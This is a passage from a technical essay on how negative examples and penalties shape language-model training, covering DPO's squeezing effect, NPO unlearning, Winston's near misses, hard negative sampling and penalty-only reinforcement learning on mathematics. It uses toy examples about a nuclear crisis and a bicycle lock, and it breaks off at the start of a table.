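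The remedy was to run SFT on the rejected responses as well as the preferred ones before DPO, so that the later penalties would fall on likely responses rather than unlikely ones. This version was slightly worse before DPO, winning 47% of comparisons with a normally trained model. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% as judged by GPT-3.5 Turbo and 60% as judged by Claude 3 Haiku.

The DPO stage was identical in both versions, so the result is good evidence that squeezing does harm. The method is less attractive for teaching limits. Ren and Sutherland reason that both responses in a pair are often reasonable, so raising the probability of both does no damage. But if someone rejected a response because it was dangerous, the developer would first have to teach the model to give it.

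### What a pair does

DPO combines a reward and a penalty. Differentiating its loss gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[w\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

$$w = \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_l) - \beta \log \rho(y_w)\big)$$

where ρ is again the ratio of a response's current probability to its probability under the reference model. The first gradient in the brackets rewards the preferred response and the second penalises the rejected one. The factor *w* sets the strength of both. It starts at one half for every pair, rises towards 1 if the model moves the wrong way, and falls towards 0 as the preferred response pulls ahead. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the model has not yet learned to separate.

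With β at 0.1, a common setting, *w* falls slowly. To bring it down to 0.1, the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's has to grow by a factor of 9<sup>10</sup>, or about 3.5 billion. Over 100 tokens, that is a change of only about 25% per token, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Still, the penalty can continue long after the rejected response has become very unlikely.

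Researchers disagree about how much protection *w* gives. Tuan and Wang (2024), in *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples*, point out that *w* goes to zero as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, so DPO stops by itself. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, argues that *w* often shrinks too little for "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already considers unlikely. It attributes the squeezing effect to the remaining penalty. Both can be right, since the damage may occur before *w* vanishes.

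In the crisis example, a pair gives nearly the full benefit of both the reward and the penalty, and the favourite gains no probability. If talks are the preferred response and the nuclear strike is the rejected one, and the step size gives the reward and the penalty the same strength as in the table, their effects on the scores of the other three actions cancel exactly. The resulting probabilities are 0.245 for talks, 0.135 for sanctions, 0.406 for the conventional strike, 0.180 for the demonstration and 0.033 for the nuclear strike. The pair uses two labelled responses, while each of the other steps used one.

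Tuan and Wang derive the same cancellation for language models, but it requires the model to be in nearly the same state when it produces the two tokens. In one of their examples, "I'm doing great today" is paired with "I'm doing great yesterday". If the prompt is the same, the reward and the penalty cancel over the first three words and affect only the last. Longer responses usually diverge early. After that, the reward and the penalty apply in different contexts, and Ren and Sutherland note that squeezing still dominates when the contexts are dissimilar.

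Tuan and Wang's experiments fit this. On a dataset of conversations with preferred and rejected replies, DPO produced the widest gap between the two, but it also made the model assign much lower probability to the preferred replies.

### Penalties that fade

The plain penalty lowers a response's score most when the response is already unlikely. The score falls by η(1 − *p<sub>y</sub>*), where *p<sub>y</sub>* is the response's probability. With η at 1, the score falls by 0.1 for a response with probability 0.9 and by 0.99 for one with probability 0.01.

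Unlikelihood training, which Welleck and colleagues introduced in 2020, reverses this. It adds the term −log(1 − *p<sub>y</sub>*) to the loss for each token that the model should avoid. The penalised score then falls by η*p<sub>y</sub>*, which, with η = 1, is 0.9 for a token with probability 0.9 and 0.01 for a token with probability 0.01. The method was originally meant to stop models from repeating themselves, so the negative examples were words that had already appeared in the text and needed no labelling. It is weak against a rare catastrophe. In the crisis, one unlikelihood step would lower the probability of the nuclear strike only from 0.10 to 0.089.

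Negative preference optimization (NPO) penalises unwanted text strongly at first, then less as training proceeds. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) developed it in *Negative Preference Optimization* for unlearning, which means making a model forget part of its training data. The usual method had been gradient ascent, a plain penalty on the text to be forgotten, which has no natural stopping point because the logarithm of a probability can fall without limit. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) notes that many such methods just flip the sign of the learning rate, and so lose the convergence guarantees that come with minimising a well-defined loss.

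Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning on TOFU, a benchmark of biographies of 200 invented authors. Gradient ascent briefly made the model forget the chosen biographies, but its general usefulness soon dropped to zero and it produced gibberish, a failure they call catastrophic collapse.

To get NPO, they took the DPO loss and dropped the preferred response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\big(1 + \rho(y)^{\beta}\big)\Big]$$

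Here the average runs over the negative examples. The loss cannot go below zero, and its derivative with respect to log π<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*) is

$$2\,\sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y)\big) = \frac{2\rho(y)^{\beta}}{1+\rho(y)^{\beta}}$$

This is the force of the penalty. At the start, ρ and the force are both 1, as with a plain penalty. As the response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model, ρ shrinks and the force goes to zero. The next table shows the nuclear strike penalized five times in a row, first with the plain penalty and then with NPO at β = 1.

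| Action | Start | Five plain penalties | Five NPO steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.060 |
| Sanctions | 0.15 | 0.019 | 0.099 |
| Conventional strike | 0.45 | 0.939 | 0.686 |
| Nuclear demonstration | 0.20 | 0.032 | 0.148 |
| Nuclear strike | 0.10 | under 0.001 | 0.007 |

Plain penalties nearly eliminated talks, mostly in steps taken after the nuclear strike was already rare. NPO does less damage, though it still makes the most likely response more likely. Its effect depends heavily on β. After one step, the penalty's force has fallen to 0.48 with β at 1 but only to 0.94 with β at 0.1, and Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO becomes gradient ascent as β approaches zero. They also prove that, under their assumptions, NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. On TOFU, NPO was the first method to give reasonable results when the model had to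 forget half of the authors. Earlier methods already struggled when it had to forget a tenth.

NPO weakens its penalty as a response's probability falls relative to its starting value, and it sets no absolute level that the probability must reach. With β at 1, the penalty on a response that began at a probability of 0.9 has less than a fifth of its original force once the probability is down to 0.09, which is still far too high for a response that breaks a serious rule.

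A fading penalty also doesn't control which answers become more likely in place of the penalized one. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for tasks in which a check can prove an answer wrong but not right, such as a short list of tests for a computer program. The method samples a group of answers to each prompt, applies NPO to the failures, and multiplies the penalty by the share of the group that passed. If every answer failed, there is no penalty, because the model would have no good alternatives to shift probability to. The method never rewards the answers that passed, and uses them only as a sign that the model can produce better answers than the failures.

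In the crisis, this rule would withhold the penalty whenever all the sampled actions failed the checks. It would not help if the checks covered only nuclear weapons, because every conventional strike would then pass.

### Whose responses to penalise

The squeezing effect is worst when the model is very unlikely to give the penalised response, so the source of the negative examples matters. On-policy responses, which are sampled from the model being trained, are mostly ones it is likely to give, while responses from people or other models may be very unlikely.

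Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known early comparison in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. At the time it was unclear whether preference training needed penalties or fresh samples, or whether SFT on the preferred responses was enough. They began with artificial tasks in which they could control how often the model already produced the best responses. In one, shorter responses were always better, so the model rarely produced the best ones. In another, the best responses were those closest to the average length, which the model produced very often.

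DPO clearly beat SFT on the preferred responses when ideal responses were rare, but the two performed about the same when ideal responses were already common. In a still simpler task, where each response was a single token, a method without penalties did better. So a penalty seems to help most when the model has to change its behavior a lot.

They isolated the penalty more directly in a task with ten-token responses. They took a method that only imitates the best of several responses and added a term that lowers the probability of the worse ones. With this term, the method improved substantially and performed almost as well as a close relative of DPO. This is better evidence for penalties than a comparison of DPO with SFT, because the rest of the method stayed the same.

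DPO's advantage carried over to real preference data, in tests on models of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters with a reward model as the judge. Tajwar and colleagues also found that SFT on the preferred responses raised the probability of the rejected ones, which were not used in that training, presumably because the two were similar. SFT alone did little to widen the gap between their probabilities. DPO widened it in both models, but only in the larger one, whose training pairs were also more distinct, did the preferred responses become more likely and the rejected ones less likely. In the smaller model, both became less likely and other responses became more likely.

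Separately, methods that sampled new responses from the current model more often learned faster when ideal responses were rare, and on-policy DPO did best in those tasks. These experiments are now mainly of historical interest for practitioners, since the models were small and few leading developers still use DPO. But the reinforcement learning that replaced it also combines fresh samples with penalties.

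Tajwar and colleagues explain the results with a distinction between "mode-seeking" and "mode-covering" objectives. Let *q* be the ideal distribution over responses and *p* the model's. The distance between them, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, comes in two versions:

$$\text{forward: } \sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i} \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Suppose the ideal in the crisis is to choose talks half the time and sanctions half the time. A model that always chooses talks has a reverse divergence of 0.69, but its forward divergence is infinite because it never chooses sanctions. A model that gives 0.45 to talks, 0.45 to sanctions and 0.10 to the nuclear strike has a forward divergence of 0.11, but its reverse divergence is infinite because it sometimes chooses the strike, which has zero probability under the ideal.

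SFT on good responses minimises the forward KL divergence, which favours covering all the good responses even if a few bad ones get some probability. On-policy reinforcement learning minimises a form of the reverse KL divergence, which penalises forbidden responses much more than missing some good ones. Tajwar and colleagues prove both results. They show a weaker result for DPO and similar methods on fixed data: the probability taken from rejected responses goes disproportionately to the responses the model already considers most likely. They treat this as an advantage because the model can quickly concentrate on one good kind of response. Ren and Sutherland describe the same tendency as squeezing. Whether it helps depends on whether the responses that gain probability are good.

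On-policy training can only act on responses the model produces, so it may miss some unacceptable ones, even though the reverse divergence looks like the right measure for teaching a model its limits. A response with a probability of one in a thousand appears about once in a thousand samples, and a rarer one may never appear during training. A developer who wants to penalise it anyway has to write it or take it from another model. The penalty then falls on a response to which the model already assigns a very low probability, which is when squeezing is strongest.

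## Negative examples that are almost right

A developer who writes negative examples has to decide how bad to make them. One of the oldest answers in machine learning is to make them almost right. It goes back to Patrick Winston's 1970 MIT thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples*, which describes a program that learned concepts such as "arch" from arrangements of toy blocks.

Winston went through the arch example in a 2010 lecture. The program works from a description that lists the blocks in a scene and the relations between them. Its first example is an arch in which two upright blocks support a white brick. The program takes the whole description as its model of an arch, but the model doesn't yet distinguish essential details from incidental ones. The teacher then takes the brick off and says that this is not an arch. The only change is that the uprights no longer support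 the brick, so the program replaces "support" with "must support". Next the teacher puts the brick back and pushes the uprights together. That isn't an arch either, so the program adds "must not touch". Winston calls this kind of negative example a near miss.

Good examples loosen the model, while near misses tighten it. An arch with a red top shows the program that the top need not be white, and one with a wedge on top shows that it need not be a brick. A near miss should differ from the model in only one respect. If the teacher took the brick off and also painted it red, the program couldn't determine which change made the example wrong.

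The same reasoning applies to the thief's guide to the bicycle lock, which gives the number of combinations, a quicker method and a time when the thief is unlikely to be seen. If a labeller rejects the whole guide, seven of the eight possible rules about which parts the developer forbids still fit. If the labeller also approves the guide without the time, the only rule that still fits is the one that forbids just the time.

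A language model has no such list of relations to edit, and a single example usually changes it very little. We therefore need experiments to find out whether near misses help it.

### One adapter for right answers, another for wrong ones

Hamdan and Yuret wanted to vary the number of good and bad examples independently, which is impossible with DPO's pairs. They took Mistral-7B and trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify a frozen model. One adapter learned to imitate correct answers to multiple-choice questions and the other learned to imitate incorrect ones. The combined system gives each option *a* for a question *q* the score

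$$s(a) = \log \pi_{+}(a \mid q) - \log \pi_{-}(a \mid q)$$

and chooses the option with the highest score. Here π<sub>+</sub> is the model with the first adapter and π<sub>−</sub> is the model with the second.

One of the questions asks which substance is a compound, and the options include table salt (correct) and salt water (a mixture). Suppose the first adapter gives salt water a log-probability of −5.0 and table salt −5.5, so on its own it would wrongly choose salt water. If the second adapter gives them −4.0 and −6.0, subtracting its values from the first adapter's gives scores of −1.0 for salt water and 0.5 for table salt, so the system chooses table salt.

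The questions came from ARC, a collection of school science questions, with 6,615 for training and 1,172 for testing. For each negative example, Hamdan and Yuret paired a training question with one of its wrong options, chosen at random. They repeated the experiment with two other models and with HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model chooses the best ending for a short text. The table gives the percentage of test questions each version answered correctly.

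| Model and benchmark | Before training | SFT on correct answers | Both adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ARC | 60.0 | 66.3 | 81.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, ARC | 63.7 | 64.1 | 80.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, ARC | 52.2 | 54.9 | 73.2 |
| Mistral-7B, HellaSwag | 83.2 | 84.7 | 96.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, HellaSwag | 84.6 | 83.6 | 95.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, HellaSwag | 73.1 | 72.5 | 90.7 |

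Most of the improvement came suddenly. On ARC, going from 64 to 128 negative examples raised Mistral-7B's accuracy by nearly 15 points in only eight training updates. By comparison, doubling the number of correct answers in SFT added less than one point on average.

Because the combined system had twice as many examples as SFT, Hamdan and Yuret also tested a version that learned from wrong answers alone, with the untrained model in place of the first adapter. Its learning curve was similar, with the same jump after a few hundred examples.

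They also varied how plausible the wrong answers were. Some came from the same question ("salt water"), some from a different ARC question ("reduce the energy requirements") and some from another benchmark ("is playing the piano"). More plausible answers worked better, as Winston would have expected. But even the unrelated ones brought accuracy to about 70%, higher than SFT achieved with thousands of correct answers.

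To see why, Hamdan and Yuret measured the probabilities of answers to the test questions. The first adapter made correct answers more likely but hardly lowered the probability of the most tempting wrong ones. The second made wrong answers much more likely and correct ones less likely, although its training had included no correct answers. A few hundred wrong answers cannot teach a model much science, so they conclude that the model already had the knowledge and that the negative examples helped to bring it out.

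### What the jump in accuracy measures

These results are weaker evidence for penalties than they seem, because both adapters learned by imitation, without penalties. Imitating correct answers made the first adapter slightly less likely to give wrong ones, but only as a side effect, and the subtraction happens only when the system scores the options. The squeezing effect therefore could not arise. The combined system also can't easily write text, and Hamdan and Yuret tested it only on multiple-choice questions. They recommend it for checking answers, which is sensible, but a chatbot has to find a good response among far more than four options.

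The subtraction might also help for reasons that have little to do with recognising errors. Hamdan and Yuret do not test two such explanations.

One possible explanation is that some answers are likely whatever the question is. "Salt water" is a common phrase, so a model may give it a fairly high probability after almost any chemistry question. If both adapters share this bias, subtracting one log-probability from the other cancels it. The run with unrelated text suggests that something like this happens. An adapter trained to imitate phrases like "is playing the piano" learns nothing about which science answers are wrong, yet subtracting its scores still gave about 70%, compared with 66% for SFT. So perhaps four of the 15 points separating the full system from SFT come from this kind of correction. The run with answers to other ARC questions should correct the bias even better, because an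 adapter trained on mismatched questions and answers can learn little except which answers are common.

The other explanation is that wrong options have a style of their own. This is a serious worry for HellaSwag, because a language model wrote its wrong endings and people wrote the right ones. An adapter that imitates the wrong endings may only learn to write like that model, and the difference between the two scores would then separate machine text from human text. The worry is smaller for ARC, whose wrong options come from exam writers, though they may have habits too. The sudden jump fits this explanation as well as it fits hidden knowledge, since a model can pick up a style from a hundred examples. One check would be to hide the questions and score the options alone. If accuracy on ARC stayed well above 25%, the system would be relying partly on style.

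Neither explanation easily accounts for the whole result on ARC. Plausible wrong answers beat unrelated text by about 11 points with the rest of the method unchanged, a large difference. But the plausible answers were also closer in style to the test's wrong options, so even this comparison doesn't completely isolate plausibility.

### How bad the rejected response should be

DPO does penalise the rejected response, so experiments that vary its quality are more directly relevant. The most systematic is by Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*. They sampled 200 responses to each prompt from the model they were going to train and scored them with a reward model. For each prompt, they picked seven responses: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and the ones closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that prompt's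 scores.

Seven responses make 21 possible pairs. Xiao and colleagues trained four different models separately on each kind of pair, producing 84 trained models. They tested these on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares answers to 805 questions with those of a reference system. The table gives the length-adjusted win rates for pairs in which the preferred response was the best of the 200.

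| Rejected response | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 7.5 | 23.8 | 6.9 | 17.6 |
| Worst | 16.8 | 43.1 | 15.9 | 33.5 |
| μ − 2σ | 19.1 | 48.1 | 19.6 | 34.2 |
| μ − σ | 18.6 | 47.8 | 17.3 | 31.7 |
| μ | 17.8 | 47.7 | 17.3 | 28.9 |
| μ + σ | 17.6 | 38.1 | 16.1 | 23.3 |
| μ + 2σ | 10.6 | 25.9 | 8.0 | 19.8 |

For all four models, the best response to reject was the one scoring two standard deviations below the mean (μ − 2σ). If the scores follow a normal curve, as Xiao and colleagues assume, only about five of the 200 responses are worse, so it is hardly a near miss. Rejecting a response almost as good as the preferred one lost most of the benefit of training. Rejecting the very worst response also reduced the benefit, but by less.

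The training loss gives some idea of why. When the two responses had nearly the same score, the loss barely fell, which suggests that the model couldn't learn to tell them apart. The loss fell furthest when the best response was paired with the worst, but the resulting model did less well on new questions. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to outliers. They recommend using the worst of five random responses as the rejected one. If scores follow a normal curve, that response averages about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, closer to μ − σ than to μ − 2σ. However, the table suggests that the exact position doesn't matter much for most of the models.

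Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HPS*, recommend going much closer to the preferred response. HPS stands for hard preference sampling, and a "hard" response is one that scores nearly as well as the best. They object to training on full rankings because a ranking makes a harmful response "preferred" whenever there is a more harmful one below it. Their method treats only the top response as preferred and draws one of the others as the rejected response, with probability

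$$q(y_i) = \frac{e^{\gamma r_i}}{\sum_{j \ge 2} e^{\gamma r_j}}$$

where *r<sub>i</sub>* is the reward model's score for response *i*, and the sum leaves out the top response. The number γ rises from −5 to 5 in the course of training. At −5 the method mostly draws the worst responses. At 5, a response that scores one point higher than another is about 148 times as likely to be drawn, so the rejected response is usually a close rival of the best.

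They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 100 responses per prompt and compared this method with ordinary DPO on the best and worst responses. On HH-RLHF, the average reward was practically the same (0.430 against 0.431), but the margin, log ρ(*y<sub>w</sub>*) − log ρ(*y<sub>l</sub>*), rose from 0.35 to 2.72. Twenty people rated the answers to 30 prompts on a five-point scale and gave the new method 3.93 and DPO 3.82. The preference was stronger with a judge model, which chose the new method's answers in 59% of comparisons on HH-RLHF and DPO's in 14%.

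Zou and colleagues take the larger margin as a sign that the model will produce fewer harmful responses, but they did not count harmful responses. A margin can grow even while the preferred response becomes less likely. The results on PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset most concerned with safety, are also odd. Training on that dataset left the margin almost where DPO had it (−5.36 against −5.44), while models trained on HH-RLHF had much larger margins on PKU-SafeRLHF (5.73 against 1.35). For each measure, Zou and colleagues sampled five responses and reported only the highest-scoring one. This is a poor way to look for unacceptable responses, because a bad answer can do harm even if the best of the five is good.

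### Errors that look convincing

A reward model's score is only one way to measure how nearly right a response is. Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, looked for mathematical solutions that are wrong but convincing. Such solutions are hard to collect, because a model that reasons well usually gets the right answer. So they used reinforcement learning to train a model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to be wrong. Its reward was

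$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \lambda_r m + \lambda_c c & \text{if the answer is wrong} \\ \lambda_c c & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -1 & \text{if the format is faulty} \end{cases}$$

where *m* is a reward model's score for the solution, *c* is a judge model's mark for coherent reasoning, and the λs are weights. The penalty for faulty format stops the model from being wrong in a trivial way, for example by leaving the answer box empty.

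Ordinary wrong solutions mostly contained faulty logic, while convincing wrong solutions more often relied on a false fact or a misremembered theorem in an otherwise orderly argument. In one example, the reward model scored a convincing wrong solution slightly above the correct one.

Di and colleagues then used DPO to further train three models that had already gone through reinforcement learning on mathematics. The preferred responses were each model's own correct solutions, and only the source of the rejected ones varied. The table gives the mean score on seven benchmarks, five of them in mathematics. The means are recalculated from the individual scores because the published averages divide the sum of seven scores by eight.

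| Further training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1 | 36.7 | 28.0 |
| DPO, ordinary wrong solutions | 44.4 | 32.3 | 27.4 |
| DPO, wrong solutions from a model trained with a judge | 44.2 | 36.6 | 25.7 |
| DPO, convincing wrong solutions | 45.6 | 37.4 | 28.3 |

Only the convincing errors improved all three models, and only by 0.3 to 0.6 points. The abstract's figure of 2.03% for the 7B model does not match the individual scores. The largest gain in mathematics was on the 2024 AIME, a competition for school students, where the 7B model went from 33 correct answers in 300 attempts to 44. Its score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, fell from 39.9 to 36.4. The evidence that the other negative examples did harm is stronger. Ordinary wrong solutions lowered the smallest model's score by more than four points.

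Another experiment started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without the earlier reinforcement learning. Training on convincing errors raised its average math score from 33.3 to 34.5. When Di and colleagues no longer required the errors to score well with the reward model, the average was 32.3, lower than before training. When they dropped the requirement that the answers be wrong, it fell to 27.0. Some of the "rejected" solutions were then presumably correct, so DPO was training the model to avoid correct solutions.

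### Close in wording or close in quality

A developer can also create a near miss by lightly editing the rejected response to produce the preferred one. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer 32,000 prompts, then asked GPT-4-turbo, a stronger model, to improve each answer while changing as little as possible. In this method, which they call CLAIR, the original answer is the rejected response and the revision is the preferred one.

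The control used the same rejected responses, but GPT-4-turbo wrote the preferred ones from scratch. A third dataset paired two of Llama's own answers, with GPT-4-turbo as the judge of which was better. D’Oosterlinck and colleagues trained on each dataset with several methods, including DPO and a new one called APO-zero, whose loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w)\big) + \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)$$

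Unlike DPO's loss, this one has a separate term for each response, so it pushes the preferred response above its starting probability and the rejected one below. The next table gives the change in accuracy, in points, on the June 2024 version of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. Each figure is for the best of 18 checkpoints, so all of them are biased somewhat upward.

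| Pairs | SFT on preferred responses | DPO | APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of Llama's own answers | +0.65 | +4.00 | +4.65 |
| Llama's answer and its revision | +0.95 | +0.55 | +7.65 |
| Llama's answer and a new GPT-4-turbo answer | +2.45 | −5.00 | −1.70 |

The bottom two rows are the cleanest comparison because their rejected responses are identical and the same strong model produced the preferred ones, by revising Llama's answers in one row and writing new answers in the other. When training only imitated the preferred responses, the new answers worked better than the revisions. When training also penalised Llama's answers, the revisions worked far better, by more than nine points with APO-zero. This is probably because a revision differs from the original mainly in its improvements, while a new answer also differs in length, structure and tone, and the trained model can learn any of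 these differences.

Minimal revisions did not help plain DPO much on these questions, perhaps because DPO can lower the probability of both responses when they are very similar. On the August version of the test, DPO gained about five points from the revisions and about as much from pairs of Llama's own answers. Also on that version, APO-zero's advantage from training on revisions instead of Llama's own pairs shrank to 0.6 points. Unlike the one-block changes Winston's teacher made, the revisions were also larger than "minimal" suggests. On average, an answer and its revision shared only 43% of their combined vocabulary, and turning one into the other took about 1,100 single-character edits.

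Still, the experiment helps explain why the other studies seem to disagree. Two responses can be close in wording or close in quality. "There are 1,000 combinations" and "There are 30 combinations" have nearly the same wording, but only one is right. Two correct replies about the lock may share hardly any words and be equally good. Winston's near misses are of the first kind, since each looks much like an arch but clearly isn't one. CLAIR's pairs are roughly of this kind too, and so are the convincing errors in mathematics, which share the form of a correct solution. The pairs that failed for Xiao and colleagues were close in quality but not necessarily in wording. Such a pair gives a model many differences to learn but little basis for preferring either response, and a small mistake by the reward model is enough to reverse the label.

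Hard preference sampling is the awkward case, because it also selects responses by their scores and still did better than DPO trained on the best and worst responses. However, it begins with the worst responses and reaches the close rivals only later. Xiao and colleagues also found that the very worst response was not the best one to reject. The two studies therefore agree that pairing the best response with the worst can be improved on, but they disagree about how far to move from that pairing.

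To teach a model its limits, a useful near miss would resemble an acceptable response but clearly break a rule, such as the reply about the lock if it also said when to try it. Closeness in quality is the wrong goal, because the second-best of 100 responses to a harmless question is almost certainly acceptable. Penalising it teaches the model a preference, or perhaps only a quirk of the reward model's scoring. None of these experiments built its pairs around such near misses, and most concerned wrong or less helpful answers.

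People are also most likely to mislabel responses near the boundary, and the fall to 27.0 in mathematics shows what can happen when good responses end up among the rejected ones. Winston's procedure suggests a way to reduce that risk. If a writer starts from a response known to be acceptable and adds one plain violation, the label follows from how the example was made, so no one has to judge a borderline case.

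## Training on penalties alone

DPO pairs every rejected response with a preferred one, so its results cannot show what penalties achieve alone. Zhu and colleagues tested penalties separately, using reinforcement learning on 7,500 mathematics problems. The model wrote eight answers to each problem, and a program marked each answer right or wrong. One version of the training only penalised wrong answers, while another only rewarded right ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which specialises in mathematics, and Qwen3-4B, a smaller general model.

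The difference between the two versions is a little odd, because a model's chances of being right and of being wrong add up to one, so raising the first is the same as lowering the second. In the lock example, the model gave a probability of 0.5 to the miscount, 0.4 to the correct answer and 0.1 to everything else, treated here as a single wrong answer. If training rewards the correct answer whenever it comes up, with a step size of 1, the average change per sample is +0.24 to the correct answer's score, −0.20 to the miscount's and −0.04 to the rest. If training penalises the two wrong answers instead, the average changes are exactly the same.

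The difference comes from practical details, mainly the limited number of samples. A reward makes the solutions the model happened to write more likely, at the expense of correct solutions it didn't write, so the next round of samples contains more of the same. A penalty makes particular mistakes less likely without favoring any particular alternative.

### One try and 256 tries

This difference shows up when a model gets more than one try. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* tries. Zhu and colleagues drew *n* answers to each problem (256 for the larger model), counted the correct ones, *c*, and estimated

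$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

where the average runs over the problems. The fraction is the chance that *k* answers picked from the *n* are all wrong. If two of ten answers are right, for example, 56 of the 120 ways to pick three answers miss both, so pass@3 is 0.53. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 shows whether the model can find a solution at all.

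The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH test set and on AIME 2025, a school competition. It includes GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a standard method that trains on both right and wrong answers, and a weighted variant by Zhu and colleagues in which rewards count a tenth as much as penalties.

| Training | MATH, k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 256 | AIME, k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 256 |
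|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 91.6 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 22.2 | 46.7 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 90.6 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 28.4 | 50.0 |
| Rewards alone | 74.1 | 86.2 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 21.7 | 43.3 |
| Penalties alone | 75.7 | 92.4 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 29.3 | 53.3 |
| Penalties and weak rewards | 76.6 | 92.4 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 29.7 | 56.7 |

Training with penalties alone, and no reward for correct answers, raised accuracy on MATH by more than 12 points, nearly as much as GRPO. Zhu and colleagues report that it improved results at every number of tries (*k*) up to 256, but at *k* = 256 it only tied with the base model on MATH and the AMC23 competition. Training with rewards alone did about as well on the first try, but fell below the base model from *k* = 4 on MATH, *k* = 8 on AMC23 and *k* = 16 on AIME. The AIME figures are rough because the competition has only 30 problems, so the gap between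 53.3 and 46.7 is just two problems. The pattern on MATH is more convincing because it has far more problems.

Zhu and colleagues also tracked entropy, −Σ*p* log *p*, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability. Four equally likely tokens have an entropy of 1.39, but if one has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is only 0.17. On test problems, entropy fell quickly with rewards alone and more slowly with GRPO. With penalties alone, it stayed close to the base model's level throughout training. This fits the results at large *k*, because a model that keeps writing the same solution gains little from more tries.

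In the experiment with Qwen3-4B, the improvement clearly came from an ability the model had before training, and penalties alone were enough to bring it out. In its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, the model already solved 94.5% of the MATH problems on the first try. Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it with thinking switched off. It reached 94.0% with penalties alone and 93.9% with GRPO, but did not improve with rewards alone.

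The model trained on penalties alone began to get worse after several hundred updates, which did not happen with the weighted variant, which also uses weak rewards. The weighted variant also did best on AIME at every *k* except 1, so even weak rewards seem worth including.

### Familiar and unfamiliar problems

Most of these results come from Qwen models doing mathematics, at which they are unusually good. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with a Qwen model and a Llama model, and added SynLogic, a collection of artificial logic puzzles that both models nearly always got wrong. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. "Both" is DAPO, a relative of GRPO.

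| Model and test | Before training | Both | Rewards alone | Penalties alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 70.3 | 68.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 35.7 | 36.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 24.8 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 13.0 | 0.0 |

On the puzzles, penalties alone taught the models nothing, while rewards alone still helped a lot. Wu and colleagues conclude that penalties work only where a model is already strong. But in their own table, penalties helped Llama slightly more than rewards did at mathematics, where they class it as weak. A model may only need to succeed fairly often for penalties to work.

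The lock example suggests why. Rewards and penalties produce the same average step, but if one answer in a thousand is right, rewards produce it with a single push towards that answer, while penalties produce it as the small remainder of 999 pushes away from different mistakes. Most of those pushes only move probability from one mistake to another, so with limited samples, noise hides the remainder. By the same reasoning, penalties should work better when failures are rare.

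Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found penalties less useful, even on mathematics. They trained three models for 300 steps each. With a mathematical Qwen model, rewards alone and penalties alone both helped, but less than the two together. With a DeepSeek model that had already learned to reason by imitating a stronger one, either signal alone made it worse. With the third model, Qwen3-8B-Base, rewards alone taught it to guess answers without working them out. Penalties alone produced no steady progress and eventually led it to produce garbled text, because they kept moving probability from likely tokens to irrelevant ones.

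Some of the disagreement with Zhu and colleagues may come from when training stopped, since Zhu and colleagues also saw a decline in long runs. The two teams agree on the weighted variant. Tang and colleagues found that it beat DAPO for all three models, by about one point on average over five benchmarks.

### Checks that can prove only failure

Many checks, such as a short list of tests for a computer program, can prove an answer wrong but not right. Xu and colleagues call this one-sided verifiability, and they measured how one-sided several checks are. The ranges in the table cover two models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B.

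| Benchmark and check | Rejected answers that were wrong | Passed answers that were wrong | Wrong answers the check caught |
|---|---|---|---|
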